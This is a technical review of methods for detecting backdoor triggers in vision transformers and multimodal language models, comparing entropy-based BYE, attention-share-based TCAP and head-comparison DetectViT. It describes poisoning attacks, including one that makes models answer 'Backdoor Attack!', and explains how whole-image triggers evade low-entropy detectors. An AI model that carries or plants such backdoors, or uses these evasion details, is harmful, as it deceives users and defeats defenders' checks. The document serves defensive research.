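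$$\mathcal H_{\text{patch}} \lesssim \alpha \ln\frac{k}{\alpha}, \qquad \mathcal H_{\text{whole}} \le \alpha \ln\frac{T}{\alpha}$$

For the class token's rescaled row, $\alpha = 1$ and $T = 196$, so the ceiling is 0 for a trigger in one patch, $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for four patches and $\ln 196 = 5.28$ for the whole image.

If only half the attention in a multimodal model goes to the image ($\alpha = 0.5$), the same three ceilings become 0.35, 1.04 and 2.99. Entropy computed without rescaling can therefore fall just because attention has moved from the image to the text. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rescales the weights over the image tokens for this reason.

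The bound for patch triggers assumes that essentially all attention to the image lands on the trigger. Liu and colleagues present this as an idealised case, in which the model uses attention only to extract the trigger's features. The bound also assumes that the information stays in the trigger's tokens, although earlier layers may have copied it elsewhere. For whole-image triggers, they suppose that the model must collect the pattern from the whole image and so spreads its attention evenly.

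If we relax the first assumption and put 43% of the attention on one patch, the entropy ceiling rises from 0 to 3.68, as in the table. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 patches of an animal in a clean image has an entropy of 3.00, so a detector that flags low entropy could flag the clean image and pass the triggered one.

The whole-image bound is $\ln 196 \approx 5.28$, the maximum entropy of any distribution over 196 patches, so it allows every possible value from 0 up. Detection depends on a gap in entropy between clean and triggered images, which an upper bound for triggered images alone doesn't establish. Entropy could even rise under a whole-image trigger if a head that normally concentrates on the main object also starts to attend to the pattern in the background.

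### Attention drift in language models

The idea that a trigger concentrates attention had already appeared in work on text. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examined BERT, a language model that also has a class token, trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were neutral characters, words or phrases, such as "entirely". In some heads, most tokens gave their largest attention weight to the same token, often a punctuation mark or one of BERT's special markers. When the trigger was present, the largest weights moved to it, which the paper calls attention focus drifting. On film reviews, 86% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones had at least one head that drifted from punctuation or a marker to the trigger.

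Removing all the drifting heads raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22 to 32 percentage points across four datasets, so those heads were responsible for much of the backdoor's effect. Their entropy also fell on all four datasets, but this is partly expected because Lyu and colleagues had selected them for moving their attention to the trigger.

Averaging entropy over all heads can hide the change. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, trained some heads to attend to the trigger and found similar patterns of average entropy across different backdoored models.

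### BYE: removing training examples with low entropy

Rong and colleagues applied the entropy idea to multimodal models with a method called BYE, short for "Believe Your Eyes". They consider a company that fine-tunes a model on data its customers upload. An attacker has added a small black square to some of the images and replaced their answers with the phrase "Backdoor Attack!". BYE is meant to find and remove these poisoned training images.

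BYE uses the attention weights from the first token of the answer to the image tokens, inside the language model, rather than a class token's attention. LLaVA-1.5, one of the two models in the experiments, has 576 image tokens, one for each patch in a 24 by 24 grid. The vision encoder that produces these tokens has already mixed information between patches. The results are therefore direct evidence about entropy as a signal, but only indirect evidence about the class token.

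The defender fine-tunes the model on the whole dataset, which plants the backdoor, and then runs every training example through it. For each layer, BYE averages the attention over the heads and computes the Shannon entropy of the averaged weights on the image tokens. Rong and colleagues expect poisoned images to have low entropy because of what they call attention collapse, in which the trigger gets most of the attention and the relevant parts of the image get little.

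Collapse appears only in some layers, so BYE has to choose them. In each layer, it fits a Gaussian mixture to the entropies of all the examples, which means describing them as a blend of two bell curves with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$. It keeps the layers in which the curves are far enough apart:

$$\text{BSI} = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} \ge 2$$

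The bimodal separation index (BSI) is 3 when the means are 1.5 apart and the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, so BYE keeps the layer. If the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the BSI is 1.5, and BYE drops the layer. BYE then averages each example's entropy over the layers it kept, fits a second mixture to these averages, and deletes the examples in the group with the lower mean. The defender fine-tunes the model again on the remaining examples.

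BYE's performance depends heavily on which layers it uses. In a test on LLaVA with the science-question dataset ScienceQA, 48% of the examples it removed were poisoned when it used every layer, compared with 99% at the threshold of 2. At a threshold of 3, no layer qualified. Rong and colleagues knew which images were poisoned when they made these comparisons, but a real defender wouldn't know this.

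BYE also depends on analyzing many examples together. When Rong and colleagues replaced the second mixture with a fixed entropy threshold of 4.5, detection became much worse on all four datasets and varied widely between them. They report no other threshold, so a better one may exist. A defender judging a single incoming image has no second group of images to compare it with, so BYE's good results don't carry over to that task.

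Averaging over the heads before computing entropy can also almost hide a complete collapse in one head. Suppose one of 12 heads puts all its attention on a single patch and the other 11 spread theirs evenly over 196 patches. The entropy of the averaged map is 5.11, compared with 5.28 if all 12 spread it evenly.

### Results on patch triggers

ScienceQA has 6,218 training examples, of which 622 were poisoned. The table shows the results for LLaVA. Precision is the share of removed examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that BYE removed. Before filtering, the attack with the default trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time.

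| Trigger | Precision | Recall | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black square at the centre | 98.8% | 94.7% | 0.05% |
| Black square at a random position | 92.9% | 93.1% | 0.19% |
| Checkerboard square at the centre | 80.1% | 95.8% | 0.04% |
| Several squares on a grid | 78.8% | 88.6% | 1.16% |

With the default trigger, BYE deleted about seven clean examples and left 33 poisoned ones in the data. After the second round of fine-tuning, only one of the 2,017 test images produced the attacker's answer, so a filter can evidently miss some poisoned examples and still prevent the attack.

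Dividing the trigger into several squares increased the number of clean examples deleted to about 148. This fits the bounds, which allow a higher entropy when more tokens contain the trigger. But about as many clean examples were deleted with the checkerboard, which was a single square, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

Across four datasets, BYE's recall ranged from 80% to almost 100%. Attack success after filtering was at most 1.4% on LLaVA, but between 6.9% and 12.4% on the other model, InternVL2.5. On a set of satellite images, BYE left only two of 1,000 poisoned examples in InternVL2.5's training data, yet the attack still succeeded 7.2% of the time. The attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the filter worked. Every trigger in these experiments was a patch trigger, so the results don't show how a pattern covering the whole image affects entropy.

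### When the low-entropy rule fails

Liu and colleagues ran that test on ScienceQA, again with 10% of the examples poisoned. They compared BYE with their own method, TCAP, on a patch trigger and four whole-image triggers: a blended picture, a pattern of sinusoidal stripes, WaNet's warp and a change in certain spatial frequencies. The table gives F1 scores (harmonic means of precision and recall) in percent.

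| Trigger | InternVL2.5: BYE | InternVL2.5: TCAP | LLaVA-NeXT: BYE | LLaVA-NeXT: TCAP | Qwen3-VL: BYE | Qwen3-VL: TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.9 | 100.0 | 6.7 | 99.9 | 25.1 | 96.4 |
| Blended | 0.0 | 98.3 | 2.8 | 98.9 | 15.9 | 95.0 |
| Sinusoidal | 9.9 | 92.1 | 7.7 | 89.7 | 9.8 | 86.8 |
| Warped | 4.0 | 99.2 | 8.4 | 81.6 | 16.6 | 93.4 |
| Frequency | 9.6 | 85.2 | 9.2 | 88.2 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

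Deleting the entire dataset would score 18.2, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. BYE scored below that in all twelve tests with whole-image triggers.

Against the blended attack on LLaVA-NeXT, BYE had a precision of 1.57% and a recall of 14.31%. With 622 poisoned examples among 6,218, these figures imply that BYE deleted about 5,670 examples, including nearly every clean one, and kept 533 of the poisoned ones. About 97% of the remaining training data was therefore poisoned. A model fine-tuned on it answered none of the clean test questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to every triggered image.

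Entropy had separated the clean and poisoned images well, but the poisoned images had the higher values. Liu and colleagues also report that blended triggers sometimes produce abnormally high entropy. If BYE had deleted the high-entropy group instead, its precision would have been about 97% and its recall 86%. The same reversal occurs, somewhat less strongly, for the warped images on LLaVA-NeXT.

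In other cases, entropy seems to have barely distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones. For blended images on Qwen3-VL, BYE deleted about 58% of the dataset and 54% of the poisoned examples, roughly the same as deleting at random. A whole-image trigger can thus escape a test for low entropy either by raising the entropy or by hardly changing it, and which of these happens varies between models.

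BYE also had trouble with patch triggers. On Qwen3-VL, it found almost every poisoned example but also deleted about 3,650 of the 5,596 clean ones. On LLaVA-NeXT, it failed altogether. A faulty reimplementation is less likely to be the cause, because BYE's score on InternVL2.5 is close to the 95.1 that Rong and colleagues had reported. Liu and colleagues suggest that patch triggers don't necessarily cause attention collapse in recent models.

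### Entropy changes without a trigger

Ge and colleagues use entropy differently for whole-image attacks. They test whether a model has a backdoor at all by examining its attention on clean images. Their method needs a clean reference model with the same architecture and, by default, 200 clean images. It compares the entropy of the two models' attention to the image tokens in the first layer of the language model.

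One of their attacks, ShadowCast, adds a faint perturbation to the whole image. On this attack the average AUC was 0.799 with Shannon entropy and 0.892 with another measure, Tsallis entropy, which for the setting they used is

$$\mathcal H_2 = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the rescaled weight of image token $i$. Ge and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater sensitivity to the tail of the distribution. That explanation is doubtful, because squaring makes small weights count for less and leaves the largest ones to dominate the sum. Whatever the reason, training on whole-image triggers can evidently leave a trace in a model's attention even when no trigger is present. This trace helps a defender reject a suspicious model, but it can't show which incoming images carry a trigger.

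### TCAP: the balance of attention between image and text

TCAP starts with how a head divides its attention between the image and the text, which is lost when the attention within the image is rescaled. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the image, 40% to the system text and 20% to the user's question, and a whole-image trigger raises every image token's score by 1. The distribution within the image doesn't change, because every score there rises equally. But the image's share of the total rises to 64%, while the system text falls to 24% and the question to 12%.

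Like BYE, TCAP measures the attention of the first answer token after fine-tuning on the suspect data. For each head, it separately adds up the weights on the system text, the image and the question. The system text includes the standing instructions and the markers that structure the conversation. TCAP uses the system text's share of the attention as the signal because an attacker who edits images or questions can't change that text.

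Liu and colleagues found that only a few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, reacted strongly to a trigger. Some moved attention from the system text to the image. Others moved it from the image to the system text, which the researchers think helps the model keep its output coherent once it has picked up the trigger.

To find such heads, TCAP fits a Gaussian mixture of one to five bell curves to the system-text shares of each head in the last eight layers across the training examples. It divides each head's curves into a small, possibly poisoned group and a larger background group, then keeps the ten heads whose two groups overlap least. Each of these heads votes on whether each example is poisoned. TCAP statistically estimates how reliable each head is, weights the votes accordingly, and deletes the examples that are more likely poisoned than clean.

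TCAP outperformed BYE by a wide margin on whole-image triggers in every test. On blended images, it had at least 93% recall and at least 97% precision on all three models. After filtering and retraining, the blended attack succeeded on fewer than 7% of triggered images in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA, at 15.6%. TCAP also found poisoned examples with triggers in the question's text, where the image contains nothing unusual.

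It is less clear how much of this comes from measuring the system text's share of attention instead of entropy. TCAP also looks at individual heads, whereas BYE averages them, and it treats the smaller group as suspicious, whereas BYE always picks the one with lower entropy. On LLaVA-NeXT, that last change alone would have prevented BYE's worst result. When Liu and colleagues averaged TCAP's measurements over all the heads in each layer, its F1 score on blended images fell to 43.0, 22.3 and 15.3 on the three models. The choice of heads is therefore essential even with TCAP's own signal. All their ablations use attention shares, so they don't show whether entropy in well-chosen heads would have worked too.

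Those ablations are not entirely consistent. Using all layers instead of the last eight lowered the score for blended images on LLaVA-NeXT from 98.9 to 31.9, but in an appendix test with the same starting score, it fell only to 89.9. The method is also sensitive to its settings. For the sinusoidal trigger, the F1 score was 1.4 with six heads, 89.7 with ten and 77.1 with fourteen. Liu and colleagues could compare these settings because they knew which examples were poisoned. A defender wouldn't know this, and one who chose six heads would have missed nearly all the poisoned examples.

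They tested poisoning rates as low as 5%, where the score for the sinusoidal trigger fell to 81.8. A mixture needs enough poisoned examples to form a recognisable group, but an attack may succeed with fewer. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, ShadowCast succeeded 73% of the time with 0.86% of the training data poisoned.

TCAP's signal has no direct counterpart in an image classifier, which has no system text or question. The nearest equivalent is the class token's attention weight on itself, which Huang and colleagues remove when they rescale the row. They instead keep the entropy of each head and look for unusually large differences between heads, which a whole-image trigger can cause even when the average entropy stays the same.

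## DetectViT: comparing the attention heads with one another

Huang and colleagues' detector, DetectViT, compares the attention heads in each layer with one another instead of averaging them. It checks each image separately as it reaches the model, whereas BYE and TCAP need a whole training set to sort into groups. It doesn't use the model's answer, so it also works on models that write captions instead of choosing a class.

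### Complete and partial hijacking

Huang and colleagues expect attention heads to behave in two ways on clean images. Different heads should attend to different parts of the picture, because each has its own learned queries and keys. The heads should also concentrate their attention to roughly the same degree, because they share an architecture and training objective.

In what Huang and colleagues call complete hijacking, a conspicuous patch trigger draws nearly all the heads to the same small region, so the heads stop differing in where they attend. In partial hijacking, a faint pattern over the whole image affects the heads unevenly. Some spread their attention over nearly all the patches, because every patch carries the pattern, and others narrow theirs to the few patches where the pattern stands out most. In one example image from the paper, heads 2 and 5 widen their attention while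 heads 0 and 3 narrow theirs.

This describes partial hijacking but doesn't fully explain it. Raising every patch's score equally doesn't change the softmax output, so the pattern can widen a head's attention only by making the patches' scores more alike, and narrow it only by making them less alike. Huang and colleagues don't examine the scores before the softmax, so it is unclear why neighbouring heads react in opposite ways.

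### The two scores

DetectViT begins with the class token's attention in every head and layer, rescaled over the patches as described earlier. To measure whether two heads $h$ and $h'$ in layer $\ell$ attend to the same places, it computes their cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}^{(\ell)}(h,h') = \frac{\tilde a^{(\ell,h)} \cdot \tilde a^{(\ell,h')}}{\lVert \tilde a^{(\ell,h)}\rVert_2\, \lVert \tilde a^{(\ell,h')}\rVert_2}$$

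The cosine is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no patch in common. It can't be negative, because attention weights can't be. The consistency score is the average over all pairs of heads in a layer, taken from the layer where that average is highest:

$$c^{(\ell)} = \frac{2}{H(H-1)} \sum_{h<h'} \mathrm{sim}^{(\ell)}(h,h'), \qquad S_{\text{cons}} = \max_\ell c^{(\ell)}$$

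Here $H$ is the number of heads in a layer. The Base model's 12 heads form 66 pairs.

The entropy variance score measures how unevenly the heads concentrate their attention. DetectViT computes the Shannon entropy $\mathcal H^{(\ell,h)}$ of each head, takes the variance within each layer, and again keeps the highest value:

$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac1H \sum_h \big(\mathcal H^{(\ell,h)} - m_\ell\big)^2, \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_\ell v^{(\ell)}$$

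where $m_\ell$ is the mean entropy of the heads in layer $\ell$.

### Two heads and four patches

A single layer with two heads and four patches is enough to show how the scores behave. The weights are invented.

| | Clean | Complete hijacking | Partial hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Head 2 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
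| Cosine similarity | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Entropy of each head | 0.94 and 0.94 | 0.59 and 0.59 | 1.39 and 0.59 |
| Entropy variance | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Entropy of the averaged weights | 1.19 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

For the clean pair, the dot product is 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.16 and each vector's squared length is 0.52, so the cosine is 0.16/0.52 = 0.31. In the partial case, both entropies are 0.40 from their mean, so the variance is 0.16.

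The entropy variance is zero both under complete hijacking and for the clean pair, because the two heads are equally narrow in each case, so only the cosine differs. Under partial hijacking the cosine rises, but this depends on the small number of patches. A head that puts all its weight on one patch has a cosine of $1/\sqrt N$ with a head that spreads its weight evenly over $N$ patches, which is 0.5 for four patches and 0.07 for 196. In a real model, partial hijacking could therefore lower the consistency score while raising the entropy variance.

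Averaging the heads' weights first would hide the partial hijacking almost completely, because the averaged weights have an entropy of 1.18, compared with 1.19 for the clean pair. Averaging the two heads' entropies instead gives 0.99 and 0.94, which isn't much better.

Averaging can hide complete hijacking too. Suppose the trigger covers patches 1 and 2, and both heads have the weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is the same as the clean pair's, but their cosine is 1.

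Neither score depends on whether the patches with high attention are next to each other. A trigger split into pieces can still produce a high consistency score if all the heads attend to the same pieces. But if one head attends to the piece in patch 1 and the other to the piece in patch 2, the weights can be identical to the clean pair's, and neither score changes. The scores also don't show where the heads agree, so DetectViT flags an image without locating the trigger.

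With more heads, the consistency score rises substantially only if most of them converge. Suppose six of 12 heads are hijacked and become identical, while every other pair keeps a cosine of 0.31. Only 15 of the 66 pairs then consist of two hijacked heads, so the average rises to just 0.47. A single head can raise the entropy variance. When one of 12 heads collapsed onto a single patch in the previous section's example, the entropy of the averaged weights barely fell, but the entropy variance rose from 0 to 2.13.

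### The scores on real images

On clean images, the heads in real models differ less in where they attend than the toy pair does. Huang and colleagues averaged each layer's consistency score over all clean images. The highest layer average was 0.840 in the model attacked with BadViT, 0.878 with BadCLIP (a patch-trigger attack on CLIP) and 0.932 with TrojViT. On triggered images, the highest averages were 1.000, 0.998 and 0.982. The heads therefore overlap heavily in at least one layer even without a trigger. They may not share a focus, though, because two heads that both spread their attention evenly also have a cosine of 1.

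The heads also aren't especially uniform in how concentrated their attention is, even on clean images. For BadVision, the attack on LLaVA's vision encoder, which uses a whole-image trigger, the average entropy variance peaked at 1.037 on clean images and 2.259 on triggered ones. These are standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.5. The exponential of an entropy can be read as an effective number of patches, so a difference of one standard deviation on clean images means a 2.8-fold difference in how many patches a head uses. DetectViT can tolerate this variation because it only requires triggered images to score higher than clean ones on the same model.

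Taking the maximum over layers means the defender doesn't have to choose layers, which is difficult in BYE. But the maximum compares raw values, so a layer whose score is always high can hide a change in another layer. Suppose layer 2 has a consistency of 0.90 on every image, and a trigger raises layer 11 from its usual 0.40 to 0.85. $S_{\text{cons}}$ stays at 0.90 despite the large change in layer 11. A separate threshold for each layer would catch this change but create more chances for a false alarm. In the experiments, the peaks tended to occur in the deeper layers, where Huang and colleagues think the backdoor's features are most prominent.

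### Setting the thresholds

The scores differ between models, so the defender has to find out what is normal for the suspect model. Huang and colleagues run a calibration set of 64 to 128 presumably clean images through it and compute both scores for each. They set each threshold three standard deviations above the mean:

$$\tau_{\text{cons}} = \mu_{\text{cons}} + 3\sigma_{\text{cons}}, \qquad \tau_{\text{var}} = \mu_{\text{var}} + 3\sigma_{\text{var}}$$

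By default, the calibration images are 128 photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. They needn't come from the model's training data or show the classes it recognises. DetectViT then flags an incoming image if either score exceeds its threshold.

Suppose the consistency scores in the calibration set have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the entropy variances have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The thresholds are then 0.92 and 1.50. DetectViT flags an image with a consistency score of 0.95 and an entropy variance of 0.70, and one with 0.70 and 1.60. It passes an image with 0.91 and 1.45, although both scores are 2.75 standard deviations above their means, because the rule doesn't combine the two scores.

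Huang and colleagues put the chance of a false alarm below 0.15%, assuming the clean scores are normally distributed. That figure is for one threshold, but an image has two chances to be flagged, so the limit for the whole rule is about 0.27%. The mean and standard deviation are also estimates. With 128 calibration images, each threshold will typically land between 2.8 and 3.2 true standard deviations above the true mean, where the chance of a false alarm per score ranges from 0.26% to 0.07%.

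The bell-curve assumption held up well on clean test images for three of the four attacked models. On TrojViT's model, 0.91% of clean images had a consistency score more than three standard deviations above or below the mean, compared with 0.27% for a true bell curve. That is more than three times the expected share, though the difference is only 0.64 percentage points and Huang and colleagues consider it close.

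The larger problem is probably the choice of calibration images. The bell-curve test used the test images' own mean and standard deviation, whereas the thresholds were set using iNaturalist images. On TrojViT's model, the consistency threshold alone flagged 4.22% of clean images, although only 0.91% lay beyond three of their own standard deviations. The threshold must have been too low for those images, and sampling error with 128 photographs seems too small to explain the difference. Replacing the three-standard-deviation rule with the 99th percentile of the calibration scores gave broadly similar results, which is consistent with a mismatch between the calibration and test images.

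A threshold can also be too high to flag any image, since a cosine can't exceed 1. If the clean consistency scores have a mean of 0.932, any standard deviation above 0.023 puts the threshold above 1. This evidently didn't happen in the TrojViT test, where the consistency score caught most triggered images. A defender can rule it out by checking the threshold before using the detector.

### Models with a different route to the answer

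DetectViT needs a class token, and Huang and colleagues leave models without one to future work. Even when a model has a class token, its answer may not depend on it. In LLaVA-1.5, the language model receives the encoder's 576 patch tokens but not its class token. A trigger therefore doesn't have to pass through the class token to affect LLaVA's answer, and the class token's attention is only a by-product. That attention can still reveal a trigger, because the class token compares its query with the same keys that the patch tokens use. If the trigger changes those keys, the class token's attention weights are likely to change too.

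Some versions of DeiT, the family of vision transformers used in the BadViT and TrojViT tests, have a distillation token as well as a class token. Hugging Face's *DeiT* documentation describes how the model uses this token to learn from a second network during training. The final prediction can be the average of the two tokens' predictions. On such a model, DetectViT would read only the attention behind the class token's prediction. Its code would also have to skip the distillation token to avoid treating it as a patch.

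### Attention code that never stores the weights

Huang and colleagues say DetectViT adds negligible overhead because the model has already computed the attention weights. They measured 12 to 23 milliseconds per image, nearly all of which they attribute to the forward pass. But the fastest attention code doesn't keep the weights, and they don't compare their times with those of the same model running that code.

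Standard code writes the whole attention matrix to the GPU's main memory and reads it back to multiply it with the value vectors. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by processing the matrix in blocks small enough for the much faster memory on the chip. For each query, the code keeps a running maximum of the scores and a running sum of the exponentials, and corrects the partial output whenever a new block changes them. The output is mathematically the same, but the code computes the weights one block at a time and discards them after use. On a GPT-2 language model with 1,024 tokens, this reduced the time for the attention computation, including the backward pass used in training, from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

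Code that combines these steps is called fused attention. It is now the usual choice, and Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documentation lists PyTorch's fused function as the default for the vision part of multimodal models too. A defender who wants the attention weights can switch the model back to standard code, which Hugging Face calls eager mode, but the model then runs slower. The table combines benchmarks from the DeiT documentation, Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation and *Representation Shift* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), each measured on different hardware.

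| Model | Images at once | Standard | Fused | Extra time for standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 1 | 8 ms | 6 ms | 33% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, image encoder | 1 | 16 ms | 12 ms | 32% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, image encoder | 32 | 181 ms | 146 ms | 24% |
| DeiT-Small | not stated | 2,308 images/s | 3,552 images/s | 54% |

A slowdown of 24% to 54% isn't negligible for a system that already uses fused attention, but it is small compared with the slowdown from detectors that run many altered copies of each image through the model. The original claim holds if the system already uses standard attention code.

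The slowdown is also avoidable, because DetectViT needs only one row of each attention matrix. The model can keep its fused code for the main computation and calculate the class token's row separately, with the formula that Choi and colleagues give for scoring patches:

$$a_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{cls}} K^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

In the Base model, the dot products for this row take about 1.8 million multiplications over all heads and layers, compared with roughly 17 billion for the whole forward pass. Starting a few extra GPU operations in each layer would probably take longer than the arithmetic. *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) warns that separate attention calculations can cancel the gains from fused code when a method needs them at many layers. DetectViT needs them at every layer, but only for one query,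 so the slowdown should be smaller. Huang and colleagues report no timings for such a version.

Research on discarding unimportant image tokens has produced other solutions. *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) runs the fused code a second time with artificial value vectors. Each image token gets a vector with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else, so the output is the list of attention weights. *HAP* (2026) collects the statistics it needs inside the fused code and measures a slowdown of less than 2%. But those statistics are totals for each layer, and DetectViT would need each head's full row of attention weights to compute the cosine between heads.

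PyTorch's default settings can also remove the signal. According to its documentation, the *MultiheadAttention* module averages the attention weights over the heads before returning them, unless the user sets `average_attn_weights=False`. A defender who overlooks this setting gets only one distribution per layer and cannot compute either of DetectViT's scores from it.

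## How well DetectViT works, and on which triggers

Huang and colleagues tested DetectViT on four main attacks. They added the trigger to 5% of the test images and set the thresholds with 128 iNaturalist photographs.

| Attack | Attacked model | Test images | Trigger | Triggered / clean images | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-Tiny | Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) | One patch in the top-left corner | 458 / 8,686 | 100% | 1.58% |
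| TrojViT | DeiT-Small | Tiny ImageNet (64-pixel images, 200 classes) | Several patches, placed differently in each image | 500 / 9,500 | 90.8% | 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | A 32-pixel square at the centre | 2,500 / 47,500 | 100% | 0.17% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder | COCO (everyday scenes with captions) | A faint pattern over the whole image | 100 / 1,900 | 96% | 3.00% |

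DetectViT's AUC was 1.00 on BadViT and BadCLIP, 0.99 on BadVision and 0.95 on TrojViT. Huang and colleagues ran five other detectors on the same attacks. None caught more of the triggered images than DetectViT on any attack, and all had false positive rates of at least 9.7%. BackdoorIDS came closest on BadVision, where it caught 96% of the triggered images, the same as DetectViT, but wrongly flagged 16% of the clean ones.

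The BadVision result is the least certain because it comes from only 100 triggered images. DetectViT missed four of them, so given sampling error alone, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 90% to 98%.

Both perfect detection rates come from triggers that line up with the patch grid. BadViT's trigger is the size of one patch and sits in the corner, so it fills the first patch exactly. CLIP ViT-B/32 cuts a 224-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of 32-pixel patches, so a 32-pixel square at the centre fills the middle patch exactly. Neither test includes a trigger diluted across several patches, and a sticker on a real object would rarely line up this well.

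### What each score contributes

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector with only one of its two scores. Each cell below gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Score used | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between heads | 100% / 0.54% | 90.4% / 4.22% | 100% / 0.02% | 0% / 0% |
| Entropy variance | 80.35% / 1.06% | 44.2% / 1.76% | 89.52% / 0.16% | 96% / 3.00% |
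| Both | 100% / 1.58% | 90.8% / 5.94% | 100% / 0.17% | 96% / 3.00% |

The test for agreement between heads flagged none of the BadVision images and none of the clean ones. The threshold may have been too high for any image to reach, or the trigger may make the heads agree less, as the earlier calculation for 196 patches suggested it could. DetectViT would miss such a drop because it only flags unusually high agreement.

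On the three patch-trigger attacks, adding the entropy variance barely raised the detection rate. It caught two more of the 500 TrojViT images but also raised about 163 more false alarms. The two scores rarely flag the same clean image, so their combined false positive rate is nearly the sum of their separate rates. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger needs both scores and has to accept the false alarms from both.

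The entropy variance alone caught most of the BadViT and BadCLIP images, although complete hijacking should leave the heads with nearly equal entropies. The two scores can come from different layers, so perhaps only some heads focus on the trigger in one layer and nearly all of them do in a deeper one.

### Five further attacks

Huang and colleagues then tested five more attacks with the same calibration images.

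| Attack | Model and test images | Distinguishing feature | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ViT-Tiny, traffic signs | Backdoor in a self-supervised encoder | 99.37% | 5.33% | 0.99 |
| DRUPE | ViT-Tiny, traffic signs | As above, but designed to be harder to notice | 95.57% | 4.42% | 0.99 |
| Low-Frequency | ViT-Small, Tiny ImageNet | Trigger in the image's spatial frequencies | 93.40% | 7.11% | 0.97 |
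| Label-Consistent | ViT-Small, Tiny ImageNet | Poisoned training images keep their correct labels | 94.00% | 6.52% | 0.97 |
| Blended-Optimized | CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet | Optimised pattern over the whole image | 99.08% | 0.64% | 1.00 |

No other detector in the comparison had an AUC of at least 0.97 on all five. The BadVision, Low-Frequency and Blended-Optimized results are the best evidence that class-token attention can reveal triggers that are not confined to one part of the image. Comparing the heads evidently overcomes the limit that Karayalçin and colleagues saw in earlier attention-based defences, at least for some whole-image triggers.

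There is some doubt about the Low-Frequency result. Karayalçin and colleagues left this attack out of their study because it never succeeded more than 5% of the time in the vision transformers available to them. Huang and colleagues trained a different model and do not report how often the attack succeeded on it. In their tests, Scale-Up, a detector that brightens an image in steps and tracks how the predicted label changes, caught every Low-Frequency image with a false positive rate of 11%. This is some evidence that the attack worked, because the result would be hard to explain if the trigger had no control over the label.

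DRUPE uses a patch trigger, yet the entropy variance accounted for almost all of the detections. Huang and colleagues think that the way DRUPE keeps triggered images inconspicuous also keeps the heads from agreeing, and makes some heads' attention much more concentrated than others'. They conclude that a trigger's appearance doesn't reliably determine which score will detect it. This weakens the original pairing of patch triggers with complete hijacking and whole-image triggers with partial hijacking, but strengthens the case for using both scores.

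### Do clean heads look at different places?

Agreement between the heads is already high on clean images (0.84 to 0.93 on average at its peak). This is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the agreement score, that the heads attend to different regions until a conspicuous trigger makes them converge.

Studies of clean models suggest the same thing. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared ViT-Base models trained in six ways, averaging the class token's attention over 5,000 ImageNet images. In the middle and later layers of CLIP and of the model trained on labels, the attention fell on sparse patterns that had no apparent spatial meaning and recurred across heads and layers. All four main tests used models trained in one of these two ways, since DeiT models also learn from labels and LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP model. In a qualitative comparison in *ConViT* (2021),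 DeiT's attention maps also look similar across heads and layers.

Huang and colleagues support their claim by citing the work that introduced DINO, a method for training a vision transformer without labels. But Walmer and colleagues found that DINO's later heads tend to focus on the main object, so their averaged maps show a blob in the centre. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) report in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* that the heads of DINO's successor, DINOv2, also mostly concentrate on the centre of the image. These heads are often too similar to interpret separately, though they still specialise somewhat by content. Nozawa and colleagues had to add new training objectives to make the heads attend to clearly different areas.

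How much the heads differ seems to depend on the training method. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied contrastive training, which teaches a model to match two altered versions of the same image. In the later layers, the attention maps became almost identical across heads, and even across query tokens. Models trained to reconstruct hidden patches kept more varied attention.

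Most of these findings rest on averaged maps or visual comparison, so the heads may differ more on a single image than the findings suggest. Cosine similarity can also make heads look more alike than they are, because one shared peak can dominate it. For example, if two heads each put 20% of their attention on the same patch and spread the rest evenly over separate halves of the other 195, their cosine similarity is 0.86, even though they have only one patch in common. If each head puts 43% on that patch, the similarity is 0.98.

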